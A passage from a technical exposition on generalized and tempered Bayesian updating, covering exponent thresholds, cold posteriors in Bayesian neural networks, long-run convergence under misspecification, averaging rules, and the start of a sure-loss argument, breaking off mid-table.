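Most theorems about the generalized rule assume a fixed exponent, but all the methods that estimate one produce a number that varies from sample to sample. Ray and colleagues proved results that hold however the exponent depends on the data, for models with a fixed number of parameters and under some smoothness conditions. They found two thresholds for an exponent that shrinks as the sample grows:

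- If it stays much larger than 1/n, the posterior still narrows around the maximum likelihood estimate and approaches a normal distribution.
- If it stays much larger than 1/√n, the posterior mean is also as accurate as the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples.

With 10,000 observations, these thresholds are 0.0001 and 0.01. For exponents between them, the posterior still narrows, but the prior pulls its mean away from the maximum likelihood estimate by more than the usual sampling error. The exponents of roughly 1/n that Ray and colleagues got from the mixture's loss are too small for either guarantee. Miller and Dunson's exponent also falls in proportion to 1/n, but they want the posterior to stop narrowing.

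These guarantees do not ensure correct coverage, because a shrinking exponent can make the intervals much too wide. Syring and Martin (2020), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, note that a vanishing exponent can also slow learning. They suggest estimating, where possible, the largest exponent for which their theory works and using one just below it.

### Exponents above one and neural networks

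SafeBayes does not try exponents above one, but these are sometimes better. De Heide and colleagues give the example of a coin that always lands tails and a model that allows only probabilities of heads between 0.2 and 0.8. The KL-best hypothesis is 0.2, and every toss favours it over all the others. If 0.2 were true, one toss in five would land heads and favour the other hypotheses. The data are therefore more reliable than the model implies, and the analyst can safely learn faster by using an exponent above one. The critical exponent in this example has no upper limit.

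The best-known case is Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each. They often predict better with a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated than the standard one. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, define it with a temperature T below one:

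posterior ∝ (prior × likelihood)^(1/T)

This raises the prior to the same power as the likelihood, so it is Grether's rule with both exponents equal to 1/T. At a temperature of 0.1, both exponents are 10. For a normal prior centred on zero, this is the same as using the generalized Bayes rule with η = 10 and dividing the prior variance by 10. An improvement from cooling could therefore come from the narrower prior as well as from the extra weight on the data.

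Cheng and colleagues review several explanations:

- **The likelihood is wrong.** People select and clean the images in standard data sets, so the labels may be more reliable than the model assumes. An exponent above one would then be the right correction, as it is for readings with less noise than expected.
- **Training uses altered copies of images.** Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect in their experiments largely to this practice, but Nabarro and colleagues found that it can persist when the model accounts for the copies.
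- **The prior is wrong.** The usual normal prior on the weights may favour unrealistic networks.
- **The computed posterior is inaccurate.** Exact calculation is impossible for large networks, and a common approximation that treats the weights as independent can make predictions too uncertain. Cooling compensates for this.

To separate the last two explanations, Cheng and colleagues trained networks on three standard image collections without adding altered copies of the images. They combined four families of priors with several approximation methods, and lowered the temperature from 1 to one ten-millionth. The choice of prior made little difference, but the approximation method mattered much more. Methods that treat the weights as independent showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while results varied for another common approximation.

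This is evidence that approximation errors contribute to the effect, though the study covered only simple priors with fixed settings. To the extent that cooling makes up for a poor approximation, its success does not justify using an exponent above one with an exact posterior.

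## Long-run behaviour compared with standard Bayes

The critical exponent and the methods for estimating it matter most when data are limited. With enough data and a finite list of hypotheses, every constant exponent above zero leads to the same belief as standard Bayes, though a smaller exponent requires more data. The exponent can change the final belief if it keeps shrinking or if the list of hypotheses is infinite.

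### The limit under standard Bayes

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that even when the true process may be missing from the model, the posterior ends up, under certain conditions, inside a set that he called the asymptotic carrier. In simple settings this set consists of the KL-best hypotheses. If there is only one such hypothesis, its posterior probability approaches 1.

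If several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence from the true process, the posterior may never settle. With a fair coin and two hypotheses that put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other. A correct model avoids this problem, because only the true process has a divergence of zero. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even if the model is wrong, and showed that it does so for exponential families under mild assumptions.

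### Why a constant exponent leads to the same limit

Suppose that the list of hypotheses is finite, that the observations are independent draws from one process, and that a single hypothesis θ* is KL-best and has a positive prior. Suppose also that every hypothesis gives a positive probability to every outcome that can occur. After n observations with a constant exponent η, the log odds of θ* against any rival θ are

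prior log odds + η × [sum over i of ln (p(xᵢ | θ*) ÷ p(xᵢ | θ))]

By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by n approaches its expected value per observation, which is

D = KL(θ) − KL(θ*)

D is positive because θ* has the smallest divergence. The log odds therefore grow by about ηD per observation, and the rival's probability relative to that of θ* shrinks roughly as e^(−ηDn). With finitely many rivals, their combined probability shrinks to zero, so the probability of θ* approaches one.

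The exponent affects only the speed of convergence. For the coin with a true probability of heads of 2/3 and hypotheses of 3/4 and 1/4, D is one third of ln 3, or 0.366. The expected log odds reach the equivalent of 99 to 1 after about 13 tosses under standard Bayes and about 25 at η = 0.5. Individual runs vary a good deal, and only about 55 percent of them have reached 99 to 1 after 13 tosses under standard Bayes.

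The next table shows the odds in favour of 3/4 when the log odds equal their expected value, and the resulting forecast of heads:

| Tosses | Odds, η = 1 | Forecast, η = 1 | Odds, η = 0.5 | Forecast, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 6.2 to 1 | 0.681 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 39 to 1 | 0.737 | 6.2 to 1 | 0.681 |
| 25 | 9,463 to 1 | 0.750 | 97 to 1 | 0.745 |
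| 50 | about 90 million to 1 | 0.750 | 9,463 to 1 | 0.750 |

Both forecasts pass the correct value of 2/3 on their way to 3/4. The smaller exponent passes it later and stays near it for longer, but it gives no lasting protection. (A person who averages the old belief with the standard posterior, and gives the new one less and less weight, can settle on 2/3.)

The limit can also be wrong about the question that matters. Bervoets and colleagues describe a person who has to identify one of two states from signals. In the true state, a "high" signal has a probability of 2/3, but the person believes that its probability is 1/10 in that state and 9/10 in the other. Each high signal counts as strong evidence for the wrong state, and both standard Bayes and the generalized rule become certain of it. At η = 0.5, the expected log odds reach the equivalent of 99 to 1 for the wrong state after about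 13 signals, compared with about 6 under standard Bayes. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in the meantime.

The proof requires the prior's exponent to be one. If the prior is also raised to a power below one, as in Grether's rule, old evidence loses its influence over time and beliefs never stop fluctuating.

### Exponents that shrink with each observation

Suppose a person becomes less responsive over time and applies an exponent ηᵢ to the ith observation. On average, the log odds grow by D times the sum of the exponents, so the outcome depends on whether that sum has a limit.

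The exponents 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so in the coin example even an endless run of heads could not take the odds past 3², or 9 to 1. The expected log odds approach 0.73, which corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1. Belief settles before it reaches certainty, and where it settles depends mostly on the first few tosses.

The exponents 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, so belief approaches certainty, but very slowly. The expected log odds reach the equivalent of 99 to 1 after about 158,000 tosses.

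For finitely many hypotheses and possible outcomes, three conditions together guarantee certainty about a unique KL-best hypothesis:

- The exponents add up to infinity.
- They never exceed some fixed limit, such as one.
- The person sets each exponent before seeing the observation it applies to.

Chance fluctuations then become negligible compared with the sum of the exponents, by a version of the law of large numbers for weighted sums. Without the last condition, the person can become certain of the worse hypothesis. For example, if they use an exponent of 1/4 for heads and 1 for tails, their log odds change by an average of 2/3 × 1/4 × ln 3 − 1/3 × ln 3 = −0.18 per toss. They become certain that the probability of heads is 1/4, although heads come up twice as often as tails.

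Bervoets and colleagues state that the generalized rule converges to the KL-best hypothesis for varying exponents between zero and one, but their proof has a gap. It relies on a lower bound for the growth of the log odds. In terms of average logarithmic loss, the bound per observation approaches

smallest exponent × loss of θ − largest exponent × loss of θ*

They conclude that this bound is positive because θ has a larger loss than θ*. That follows if the exponents are equal. Otherwise, the bound is positive only if the smallest exponent divided by the largest exceeds the loss of θ* divided by the loss of θ. For the coin, these losses are 0.654 and 1.020, so the smallest exponent must be more than 64 percent of the largest. If the exponents alternate between 1 and 0.5, the bound is −0.14 per toss, although the log odds grow by an average of 0.27 per toss. The bound also becomes negative if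 the exponents shrink towards zero.

Their conclusion is correct under the three conditions above, but it fails when the exponents have a finite sum, a case their statement does not rule out. The correction does not affect their main theorem, which concerns the averaging rule and requires the weights to sum to infinity.

### One exponent for the whole sample

Statisticians usually apply one exponent, η, to all the data, and they may choose a smaller η when the sample is larger. A smaller η reduces the weight of the old observations along with the new ones. The total weight of n observations is n × η, and belief approaches certainty only if this product keeps growing.

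An exponent of 1/n never gives certainty, because the whole sample always counts as a single observation. In the coin example, the odds in favour of 3/4 settle at 1.44 to 1, a probability of 59 percent. Giving the ith toss a weight of 1/i does lead to certainty, because the early tosses keep their weight. With an exponent of 1/√n on the whole sample, the total weight is √n, and the expected log odds reach 99 to 1 after about 157 tosses.

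When a parameter can take any value in a range, a constant exponent makes intervals wider by a factor of 1/√η in large samples. An exponent of 0.25 doubles their width, but they still narrow as data accumulate. If the exponent itself shrinks, the prior may also pull the estimate away from the data. The next table shows this for 10,000 tosses of which two thirds are heads, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads:

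| Exponent | Equivalent number of tosses | Posterior mean | Distance from 2/3 | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.6666 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 (1/√n) | 100 | 0.663 | 0.003 | 0.047 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.639 | 0.028 | 0.133 |
| 0.0001 (1/n) | 1 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.248 |

The observed share of heads has a sampling error of about 0.005. At an exponent of 0.01, the prior shifts the estimate by slightly less than this, and at 0.001 by about six times the sampling error. The posterior at 0.001 is wide enough to include 2/3 comfortably, so the harm is to the accuracy of the point estimate.

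Ray and colleagues proved that there is a threshold for the exponent η near 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The prior moves the posterior mean away from the maximum likelihood estimate by an amount of order 1/(ηn), while the sampling error is of order 1/√n, so the two are of similar size when η is about 1/√n. In simulated logistic regressions, Ray and colleagues let η fall in proportion to n^(−1/4), n^(−1/2) and n^(−3/4). Relative to the sampling error, the gap between the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate vanished in the first case, stayed about the same in the second and grew in the third.

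They also show that, for exponential families with conjugate priors, the posterior stops narrowing if the exponent falls in proportion to 1/n. It approaches a distribution of the same type as the prior. With an exponent of 10/n, the posterior for the coin keeps a standard deviation of about 0.13 however many tosses there are.

Such small exponents may be rare in practice. Ray and colleagues tried five selection methods on subsamples of a 1988 wage survey of 28,155 American men, and none produced exponents that fell as fast as 1/n. SafeBayes overwhelmingly gave values close to one, even when the regression left out a relevant variable.

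### How little the exponent changes forecasts in large samples

A constant exponent η widens the interval for a parameter by the same factor at every sample size, but its effect on forecasts shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose someone with a flat prior takes n readings with a known noise variance of 1. The forecast for the next reading has a variance of 1 + 1/(ηn), where the 1 comes from the noise and the rest from uncertainty about the average. With 100 readings, the standard deviation of the forecast is 1.005 when η is 1, 1.010 when it is 0.5 and 1.049 when it is 0.1. The standard deviation for the average more than triples as η falls from 1 to 0.1, but uncertainty about the average is only a small part of the uncertainty about the next reading.

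In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that, for all exponents between two fixed positive limits, the forecasts approach those of the maximum likelihood estimate as the data grow, and so approach one another. The result holds even if the model is wrong, provided the posterior concentrates near the KL-best hypothesis. They also varied the exponent from 0.01 to 100 on 1,000 simulated data sets of normal readings. Forecast accuracy hardly changed once the exponent was above a threshold that seemed to fall as 1/√n. A misspecified regression gave similar results.

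An analyst therefore cannot reliably choose an exponent by comparing forecasts from a large sample, because a wide range of exponents do almost equally well. In small samples, where the choice can matter, cross-validation often picked an exponent of zero, which ignores the data, or an infinite one, which ignores the prior. For example, if a coin lands tails three times in a row, an infinite exponent leads to a forecast of tails forever. For data with two possible outcomes, McLatchie and colleagues found that the exponent still made some difference with 100 observations.

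An exponent also does not correct forecasts that are overconfident because the model is wrong. If an analyst assumes a noise variance of 4 when it is really 16, an exponent of 1/4 corrects only her uncertainty about the average. With 100 readings and a flat prior, her forecast for the next reading has a variance of 4.16, so her 95 percent forecast interval contains that reading only 68 percent of the time. Wu and Martin have proposed also applying the exponent to each hypothesis's forecast, which in this case raises the forecast's variance from 4 to 16.

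These results are compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, in which a smaller exponent greatly reduced the squared error. The standard posterior in that experiment had not yet concentrated near the KL-best hypothesis. McLatchie and colleagues assume that the posterior has concentrated, and they accept that a smaller exponent can improve predictions before then.

### Concentration when the model is correct

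Even when the model contains the true process, standard Bayes may fail to concentrate if there are infinitely many hypotheses. An exponent below one makes concentration much easier to prove, because how a wrong hypothesis usually performs differs from how it performs on average.

Divide the likelihood of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the truth and raise the ratio to the power η. The posterior probability of all hypotheses far from the truth is then their total of prior × ratio^η, divided by the same total over all hypotheses. Two facts show that this fraction approaches zero:

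1. **The denominator does not shrink fast.** If the prior gives some probability to hypotheses very close to the truth in KL divergence, these lose very little per observation. The denominator then shrinks more slowly than e^(−cn) for any positive c.
2. **The numerator does shrink fast.** For one observation, the average of a hypothesis's powered ratio over the true process is the sum over x of p*(x)^(1−η) × p(x | θ)^η. For any exponent between zero and one, this is below one for every wrong hypothesis. After n independent observations, the average is the nth power of that number. If it is at most a for every hypothesis far from the truth, with a below one, the average of the whole numerator is at most aⁿ. This holds however many hypotheses there are, because their priors add up to at most one.

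The second fact fails when the exponent is one, because the average becomes the sum of p(x | θ) over x, which is exactly one for every hypothesis, however bad. Suppose that a coin is fair and a wrong hypothesis gives heads a probability of 3/4. At η = 0.5 the average is 0.966 for one toss and about 0.00000003 for 500 tosses together, whereas under standard Bayes it stays at one.

The standard likelihood ratio nearly always shrinks too, but its average stays at one because of a few extremely rare data sets that the wrong hypothesis fits much better than the true one. With a single rival, these data sets hardly matter. But a large enough collection of rivals will contain some that happen to fit the actual data this well. This causes the failure in Zhang's example, in which each rival spreads its probability over half of the possible values.

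*Modern Bayesian Asymptotics* (Walker, 2004) explains that theorems about standard Bayes need a condition to stop hypotheses that "track the data too closely" from dominating. One option is to limit the entropy of the model, which measures how many clearly different hypotheses it contains. Another is to give complicated hypotheses exponentially small priors. In a counterexample by Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, yet the standard posterior tends to put all its mass on distributions far from it, which shows that some such condition is necessary.

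Walker and Hjort gave simple conditions for the powered posterior to converge to the truth. Kruijer and van der Vaart (2013), in *Analyzing posteriors by the information inequality*, simplified Zhang's proof of its convergence rate and showed where the simple argument fails for an exponent of one. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, extended the theory to observations that are dependent or come from different distributions. They point out that the powered posterior lets analysts use heavy-tailed priors, which the usual conditions for standard Bayes tend to exclude, and models whose entropy is hard to calculate, such as regressions in which the curve only has to be convex.

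Bhattacharya and colleagues' bound on the distance from the truth contains a factor of 1/(1 − η), where η is the exponent. The factor is 2 at an exponent of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99. It comes from the proof and is not a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.99 where standard Bayes works. They also prove that, for any given data, the posterior approaches the standard one as the exponent rises to one. In ordinary models with a few parameters, the posterior's large-sample variance is proportional to 1/η, so it falls as the exponent rises.

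It is also unclear how often standard Bayes fails in a correct model. Walker argues that this requires a "quite strange" prior, because hypotheses that are all far from the truth would have to average into a forecast close to it. He suspects that constructing such a prior would require knowing the truth. He also notes that if the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, the standard forecasts averaged over time still approach the true distribution. Kruijer and van der Vaart caution that an exponent below one works in more situations but is not necessarily better where both methods work.

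### When a smaller exponent rescues convergence

If the model is wrong, the same proof can work with the KL-best hypothesis in place of the truth. The average that matters is then

average over the true process of [p(x | θ) ÷ p(x | θ*)]^η

In a misspecified model, this average may exceed one unless η is at or below the critical exponent. Bhattacharya and colleagues use the same average in their theorem for wrong models. They show that it is at most one for all exponents below one if the model contains every mixture of its hypotheses.

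For the coin with hypotheses of 3/4 and 1/4, the critical exponent is 0.63. The average and the typical behaviour of the worse hypothesis differ sharply:

| Exponent | Typical change in its odds per toss | Average of its powered ratio per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.69 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | × 0.83 | 0.96 |

The proof for finitely many hypotheses uses the typical change, which is below one at every positive exponent, so the limit is always the same. While there are many rivals relative to the sample size, however, the average change is a better guide to the danger they pose, because a few of them will fit the data exceptionally well by chance.

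Take again the rivals that each perform against the KL-best hypothesis as 1/4 does against 3/4, but now suppose that there are a million of them, each with a prior one millionth that of the KL-best hypothesis. The table shows how many rivals have a higher posterior probability than the KL-best hypothesis, on average:

| Observations | Standard Bayes | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
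| 150 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

Both rules end up certain of the KL-best hypothesis, as the proof implies. But after 50 observations, standard Bayes is likely to favour a bad hypothesis, while the generalized rule with an exponent of 0.5 almost never does. With a billion rivals, each with a correspondingly smaller prior, the average under standard Bayes takes about 175 observations to fall to one. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals, so if the list is finite, the rivals that do well by chance eventually fall behind.

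When the list of hypotheses is infinite, standard Bayes can fail permanently, as Grünwald and Langford proved for classification, but this does not happen in every infinite model. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the standard posterior still concentrates near the KL-best hypotheses if the prior gives them enough weight and the entropy of the model is limited. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that these entropy conditions are much harder to verify for wrong models than for correct ones.

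So the two claims about convergence are consistent. Bervoets and colleagues consider a finite list and unlimited data, where the exponent cannot change the limit. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression results concern samples too small for standard Bayes to have recovered. In those regressions, a smaller exponent gives good results much sooner, but it might change the limit only for infinite models.

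Whether a smaller exponent keeps the KL-best hypothesis ahead also depends on the prior. If each of the million rivals had the same prior as the KL-best hypothesis, the rival that fit the data best by chance would overtake it at the same point under every positive exponent. A smaller exponent would only make the posterior less concentrated on that rival.

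## Underreaction by averaging old and new beliefs

With a finite list of hypotheses, a constant exponent only delays certainty. Another way of underreacting can prevent it. The linear averaging rule takes a weighted average of the old belief and the standard Bayesian posterior:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × standard posterior

A weight γ of one gives standard Bayes, and a weight of zero leaves the old belief unchanged. Bervoets and colleagues trace the rule to *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966). At γ = 0.5, the averaging rule halves each change in probability, whereas an exponent of 0.5 halves each change in log odds.

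The two rules give similar answers when evidence is weak. After one report from the sensor that is right 80 percent of the time, someone who started at even odds moves to 0.65 by averaging and 0.667 with the exponent. But suppose that a signal is a million times as probable under A as under B:

| Rule | Odds on A after one signal | Odds on A after two signals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 1 million to 1 | 1 trillion to 1 |
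| Generalized Bayes, η = 0.5 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| Averaging, γ = 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

With averaging at this weight, no signal can remove more than half of the remaining doubt. Even if B gave the observation a probability of zero, averaging would leave B with half its old probability, while the exponent would eliminate it at once. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, count this as an advantage in online prediction, where a forecaster that makes one terrible mistake may still be useful later.

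With averaging, the final belief also depends on how the evidence is grouped. Two reports for A from the sensor raise a person's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.77 if they arrive one at a time, but only to 0.72 if they arrive together.

### Reasons to average

Dynamic consistency requires people to stick to the plans they made before the news arrived. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) derives the rule from a version that relaxes this requirement when the news conflicts with prior beliefs.

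In Noor and Yang's model of limited trust, a person averages the old belief, which is right if the signal is uninformative, with the standard posterior, which is right if the signal is genuine. The weight on the standard posterior is the probability that the signal is genuine, given what was reported. Suppose someone thinks the 80 percent sensor is genuine with probability 5/9 and otherwise reports at random, like a coin toss. If they are already 90 percent sure of A, the standard posterior gets a weight of 0.65 after a report of A but only 0.39 after a report of B, because a genuine sensor would be less likely to report B.

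### When one of the hypotheses is true

Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, asked whether people who average still learn the truth. They assume independent observations and a true hypothesis with a positive prior. Forecasts then become accurate with probability one if the person underreacts and two conditions hold:

- The weight γ never falls below some fixed positive number.
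- The person sets each weight before seeing the observation it applies to.

The proof tracks the logarithm of the probability the person assigns to the true hypothesis. On average, this logarithm never falls from one observation to the next, and it can never exceed zero, so it converges. New observations then hardly change it, which is possible only if the person's forecasts match those of the true hypothesis.

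Without the second condition, a person can become certain of a false hypothesis. Suppose that a coin is fair and the hypotheses are that heads has a probability of 0.4 or 0.5. Someone who gives the standard posterior full weight after tails but half weight after heads can become certain of 0.4. They never overreact, but underreacting only to heads biases what they learn. Noor and Yang's weights also depend on the current signal, so the theorem does not cover them. In the sensor example the person still learns the truth, because each report has a likelihood ratio of 2 in the right direction.

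Overreaction, with a weight above one, is riskier. Epstein and colleagues prove that if the weights are set in advance, forecasts still become accurate with positive probability but may settle on a false hypothesis. With the same fair coin and a constant weight of 3, a person may become certain of either 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the tosses.

### Convergence to the best mixture

Bervoets and colleagues studied the same rule when every hypothesis may be false. Their main theorem assumes a finite list of hypotheses, all with positive priors, and finitely many possible outcomes, each of which has a positive probability under every hypothesis. The weights follow a fixed schedule that meets two conditions:

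- They add up to infinity, so the person never effectively stops learning.
- They fall to zero fast enough that the sum of e^(−c/γₙ) is finite for every positive c, where γₙ is the weight on the nth observation.

Weights of 1/n and 1/√n meet both conditions. Weights that halve each time fail the first, and weights of 1/ln n fall slightly too slowly for the second.

Under these conditions, the person's forecasts converge with probability one to whichever mixture of the hypotheses has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the truth is itself a mixture of the hypotheses, the forecasts converge to the truth. For the coin with hypotheses of 3/4 and 1/4, belief in 3/4 converges to 5/6, which gives the correct forecast of 2/3. Under standard Bayes or the generalized rule with a constant exponent, the forecast converges to 3/4.

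The proof has four main steps:

1. **Separate the trend from the noise.** Each change in belief is γ times the gap between the standard posterior and the old belief. Bervoets and colleagues split this gap into its average over the true process and a random remainder.
2. **Show that the noise fades.** As the weights shrink, the random parts increasingly cancel out, and belief follows the average change.
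3. **Show that the trend improves the forecast.** The average change always lowers the expected logarithmic loss of the mixture, unless belief is at a point where the average change is zero.
4. **Rule out the wrong resting points.** The average change is also zero when the person is certain of one hypothesis, or holds the best mixture of only some of them. But if a better mixture exists, at least one neglected hypothesis gains probability on average near such a point, so belief moves away.

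The last step took the most work, because the wrong resting points can form lines instead of isolated points, and standard theorems do not cover that case.

For the coin, the average change is easy to calculate:

| Belief in 3/4 | Standard posterior after heads | Standard posterior after tails | Average, with heads two thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.583 |
| 0.833 | 0.938 | 0.625 | 0.833 |
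| 0.950 | 0.983 | 0.864 | 0.943 |

When the probability of 3/4 is below 5/6, a toss raises it on average, and when it is above 5/6, a toss lowers it on average. This is because when someone is nearly certain of 3/4, heads can add very little probability, while tails can take away much more. The log odds of 3/4, however, rise by an average of 0.37 per toss whatever the current probability. With small weights, averaging adds up small changes in probability, while the generalized rule adds up changes in log odds, so the two can lead to different final beliefs.

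When a person is nearly certain of 3/4, the probability they assign to 1/4 grows on average only if the misspecification is bad in Grünwald and van Ommen's sense. The fourth step therefore relies on the same condition that makes the critical exponent less than one.

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence, which can be very slow. With weights of 1/n, the average gap between belief and 5/6 eventually shrinks in proportion to about n^(−0.16), so halving it takes roughly 85 times as many tosses. Weights of 1/√n work faster, but after 10,000 tosses the forecast still fluctuates around 2/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.013, compared with a standard error of 0.005 from counting heads. Bervoets and colleagues accept that observed frequencies would be enough in this setting, but point out that counting does not help someone who sees only one observation.

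As a reason to expect falling weights, they cite Benjamin's finding that people underreact more when they have more observations. This support is indirect because people in experiments such as Kahneman and Tversky's considered the whole sample at once.

### Uneven weights and confirmation bias

Bervoets and colleagues also allow the person to react more strongly to some outcomes than to others, as long as the relative strengths stay fixed. The person then learns as if the favoured outcomes were more common than they are. If someone multiplies the weight by 2/3 after heads and by 1/2 after tails, their forecast of heads settles at 8/11, or 0.727, which is still more accurate than 3/4. If the multipliers are 3/4 and 1/4, the apparent share of heads is 6/7. No mixture of the two hypotheses can forecast more than 3/4, so the person becomes certain of the 3/4 hypothesis.

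If people instead react three times as strongly to whichever coin outcome supports the hypothesis they currently favour, their belief in 3/4 may settle at either 1 or 0.3.

### Good forecasts and false explanations

The rule can help the person who wrongly believes that diet and sleep are independent, because a mixture of hypotheses can contain a correlation that is absent from each of them. For example, one hypothesis might be that nearly everyone eats and sleeps well, and another that nearly everyone does both badly. Diet and sleep are independent under each hypothesis, but in an equal mixture, someone who eats well probably sleeps well too.

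This person's forecasts converge to the correct probabilities, provided that the list of hypotheses is rich enough. Bervoets and colleagues describe this, less accurately, as converging to the correct causal model. None of the hypotheses includes an effect of diet on sleep, so the person still could not predict how changing their diet would affect their sleep.

The results are also mixed when the hypotheses are states of the world that the person wants to identify. Take again the person who reads signals backwards, believing that a "high" signal has a probability of 1/10 in the true state and 9/10 in the other, when it is really 2/3 in the true state. Standard Bayes takes the probability of the true state to zero. With averaging and falling weights, it settles at q, where the forecast matches the observed frequency:

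q × 1/10 + (1 − q) × 9/10 = 2/3

The solution is 7/24, or about 29 percent. This is still below one half when it should be above, but it is much less harmful than being certain of a falsehood.

Now suppose the person reads the signals in the right direction but overstates their accuracy, believing that a high signal has a probability of 9/10 in the true state and 1/10 in the other. The person would become certain of the true state with standard Bayes, but with averaging their belief in it settles at 17/24, or 71 percent, however much evidence arrives. Bervoets and colleagues conclude that averaging brings belief closer to the true state only when a person using standard Bayes would fail to learn it.

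In both cases, the belief settles at the share that makes the forecasts fit the data. This share does not measure how strongly the evidence supports the state, so betting on the state at those odds would be a mistake.

Bervoets and colleagues suggest that a belief's failure to approach certainty could be used as a test for a misspecified model. They require only that no two hypotheses make identical forecasts, but this is not enough. If a coin is fair and the hypotheses put the probability of heads at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, any belief that gives equal probability to 1/4 and 3/4 forecasts heads correctly. With weights of 1/n, belief can therefore settle on a combination of all three hypotheses even though one of them is true. The test also requires that the true hypothesis not be a mixture of the others.

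### Constant weights

If the weight stays constant and the best forecast requires a mixture, belief may keep fluctuating forever. Bervoets and colleagues prove that when the constant weight is small enough, belief is close to the best mixture nearly all the time. For the coin, with a weight of 0.01, belief in 3/4 takes hundreds of tosses to get near 5/6, then mostly stays within a few percentage points of it.

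Averaging protects against a wrong model only if the weight is small enough. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, gives a threshold below which belief never settles on one hypothesis. The test is whether mixing a share γ of another hypothesis into the KL-best one lowers the average logarithmic loss. For the coin, the threshold is about 0.35. If the hypothesis 1/4 gets a larger share than this, the forecast falls so far below 2/3 that it becomes worse than 3/4. Someone who averages with a constant weight of 0.5 therefore becomes certain of 3/4, just as under standard Bayes.

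Massari also shows that a constant weight is never much worse for forecasting than standard Bayes. On any sequence of data, the total logarithmic loss from averaging exceeds that of standard Bayes by at most

(1/γ) × ln(1/smallest prior)

With two equally probable hypotheses and a weight of 0.2, this is 3.5 for a sequence of any length. In Massari's model of a financial market, a trader who averages therefore never loses all their wealth to a standard Bayesian with the same information and patience. If a mixture forecasts better than any single hypothesis and the weight is below the threshold, the standard Bayesian eventually loses everything to the trader who averages.

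Orseau and colleagues prove a guarantee against the best fixed mixture without assuming anything about how the data arise. With N forecasters and T rounds, a suitably small constant weight keeps the extra logarithmic loss below

2√(T × N × ln N) + ln N

The loss per round therefore approaches that of the best mixture or falls below it. The worst-case bound is loose. In the coin example, it guarantees a lower loss than always forecasting 3/4 only after about 18,000 tosses. Orseau and colleagues find that a weight of one, which is standard Bayes, gives the best guarantee if the aim is only to match the best single forecaster.

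### The best mixture or the best hypothesis

The averaging rule and SafeBayes both respond to misspecification, but they serve different aims. With suitable weights, averaging finds a mixture that can forecast better than any of its members. This is hypercompression, which Grünwald and van Ommen treat as a warning sign. SafeBayes does not reward a good mixture of bad hypotheses. For the coin, its criterion therefore favours certainty in the hypothesis 3/4 over a belief of 5/6 in it, although the latter gives the correct forecast.

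The best mixture is the right target for someone who must give probabilities for the next observation, such as an insurer pricing a policy or a bookmaker setting odds. It also solves an investment problem that John Kelly posed in 1956. If each hypothesis is an asset, and the probability it gives to each state of the world is its return in that state, the best mixture is the division of wealth that grows fastest in the long run. If the truth is not a mixture of the hypotheses, the best mixture is best only for logarithmic loss, and another mixture may be better for a different purpose.

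The KL-best hypothesis is the better target for someone who needs a single usable account of the data. For example, a medical researcher may want to know which variables predict a disease and how large their effects are. A mixture of regressions with different variables and coefficients may forecast the disease well without providing a single set of variables and effects.

For forecasting, one could also add every mixture to the list of hypotheses and use standard Bayes. Bervoets and colleagues note that this would lead to the same forecasts in the long run. With two hypotheses the calculation is easy, and the extra loss relative to the best mixture grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. With many hypotheses it takes a lot of computation, whereas averaging needs only one simple update per hypothesis for each observation.

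Massari adds that learning is slower with the larger model if one of the original hypotheses is true, and that a Bayesian who is certain the truth is on the list has no reason to enlarge it. The slower learning is a real disadvantage, but the second objection does not apply to an analyst who already suspects that every hypothesis on the list is wrong.

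## Is it rational to update this way?

Philosophers call standard Bayesian updating conditionalization, because the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability conditional on the evidence. They have several arguments that any other rule is irrational, and these appear to count against any exponent other than 1.

### A sure loss

Suppose someone thinks that A and B are equally probable and accepts that the sensor is right 80 percent of the time. Conditional on a report of A, their probability for A is 0.8. But they use an exponent of 0.5, so after that report they will move only to 2/3. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three bets, each at a price the person considers fair:

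1. Before the report, the person pays $2 for a bet that pays $4 if the sensor reports A.
2. Also before the report, the person pays $24 for a bet that pays $30 if A is true. The bookmaker refunds the $24 if the sensor reports B.
3. If the sensor reports A, the person sells the bookmaker a bet that pays $30 if A is true, for $20.

| Report | Truth | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
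| B | A or B | −$2 | 0 | none | −$2 |
| A | A | +$2 | +$6 | −$10 | −$2 |
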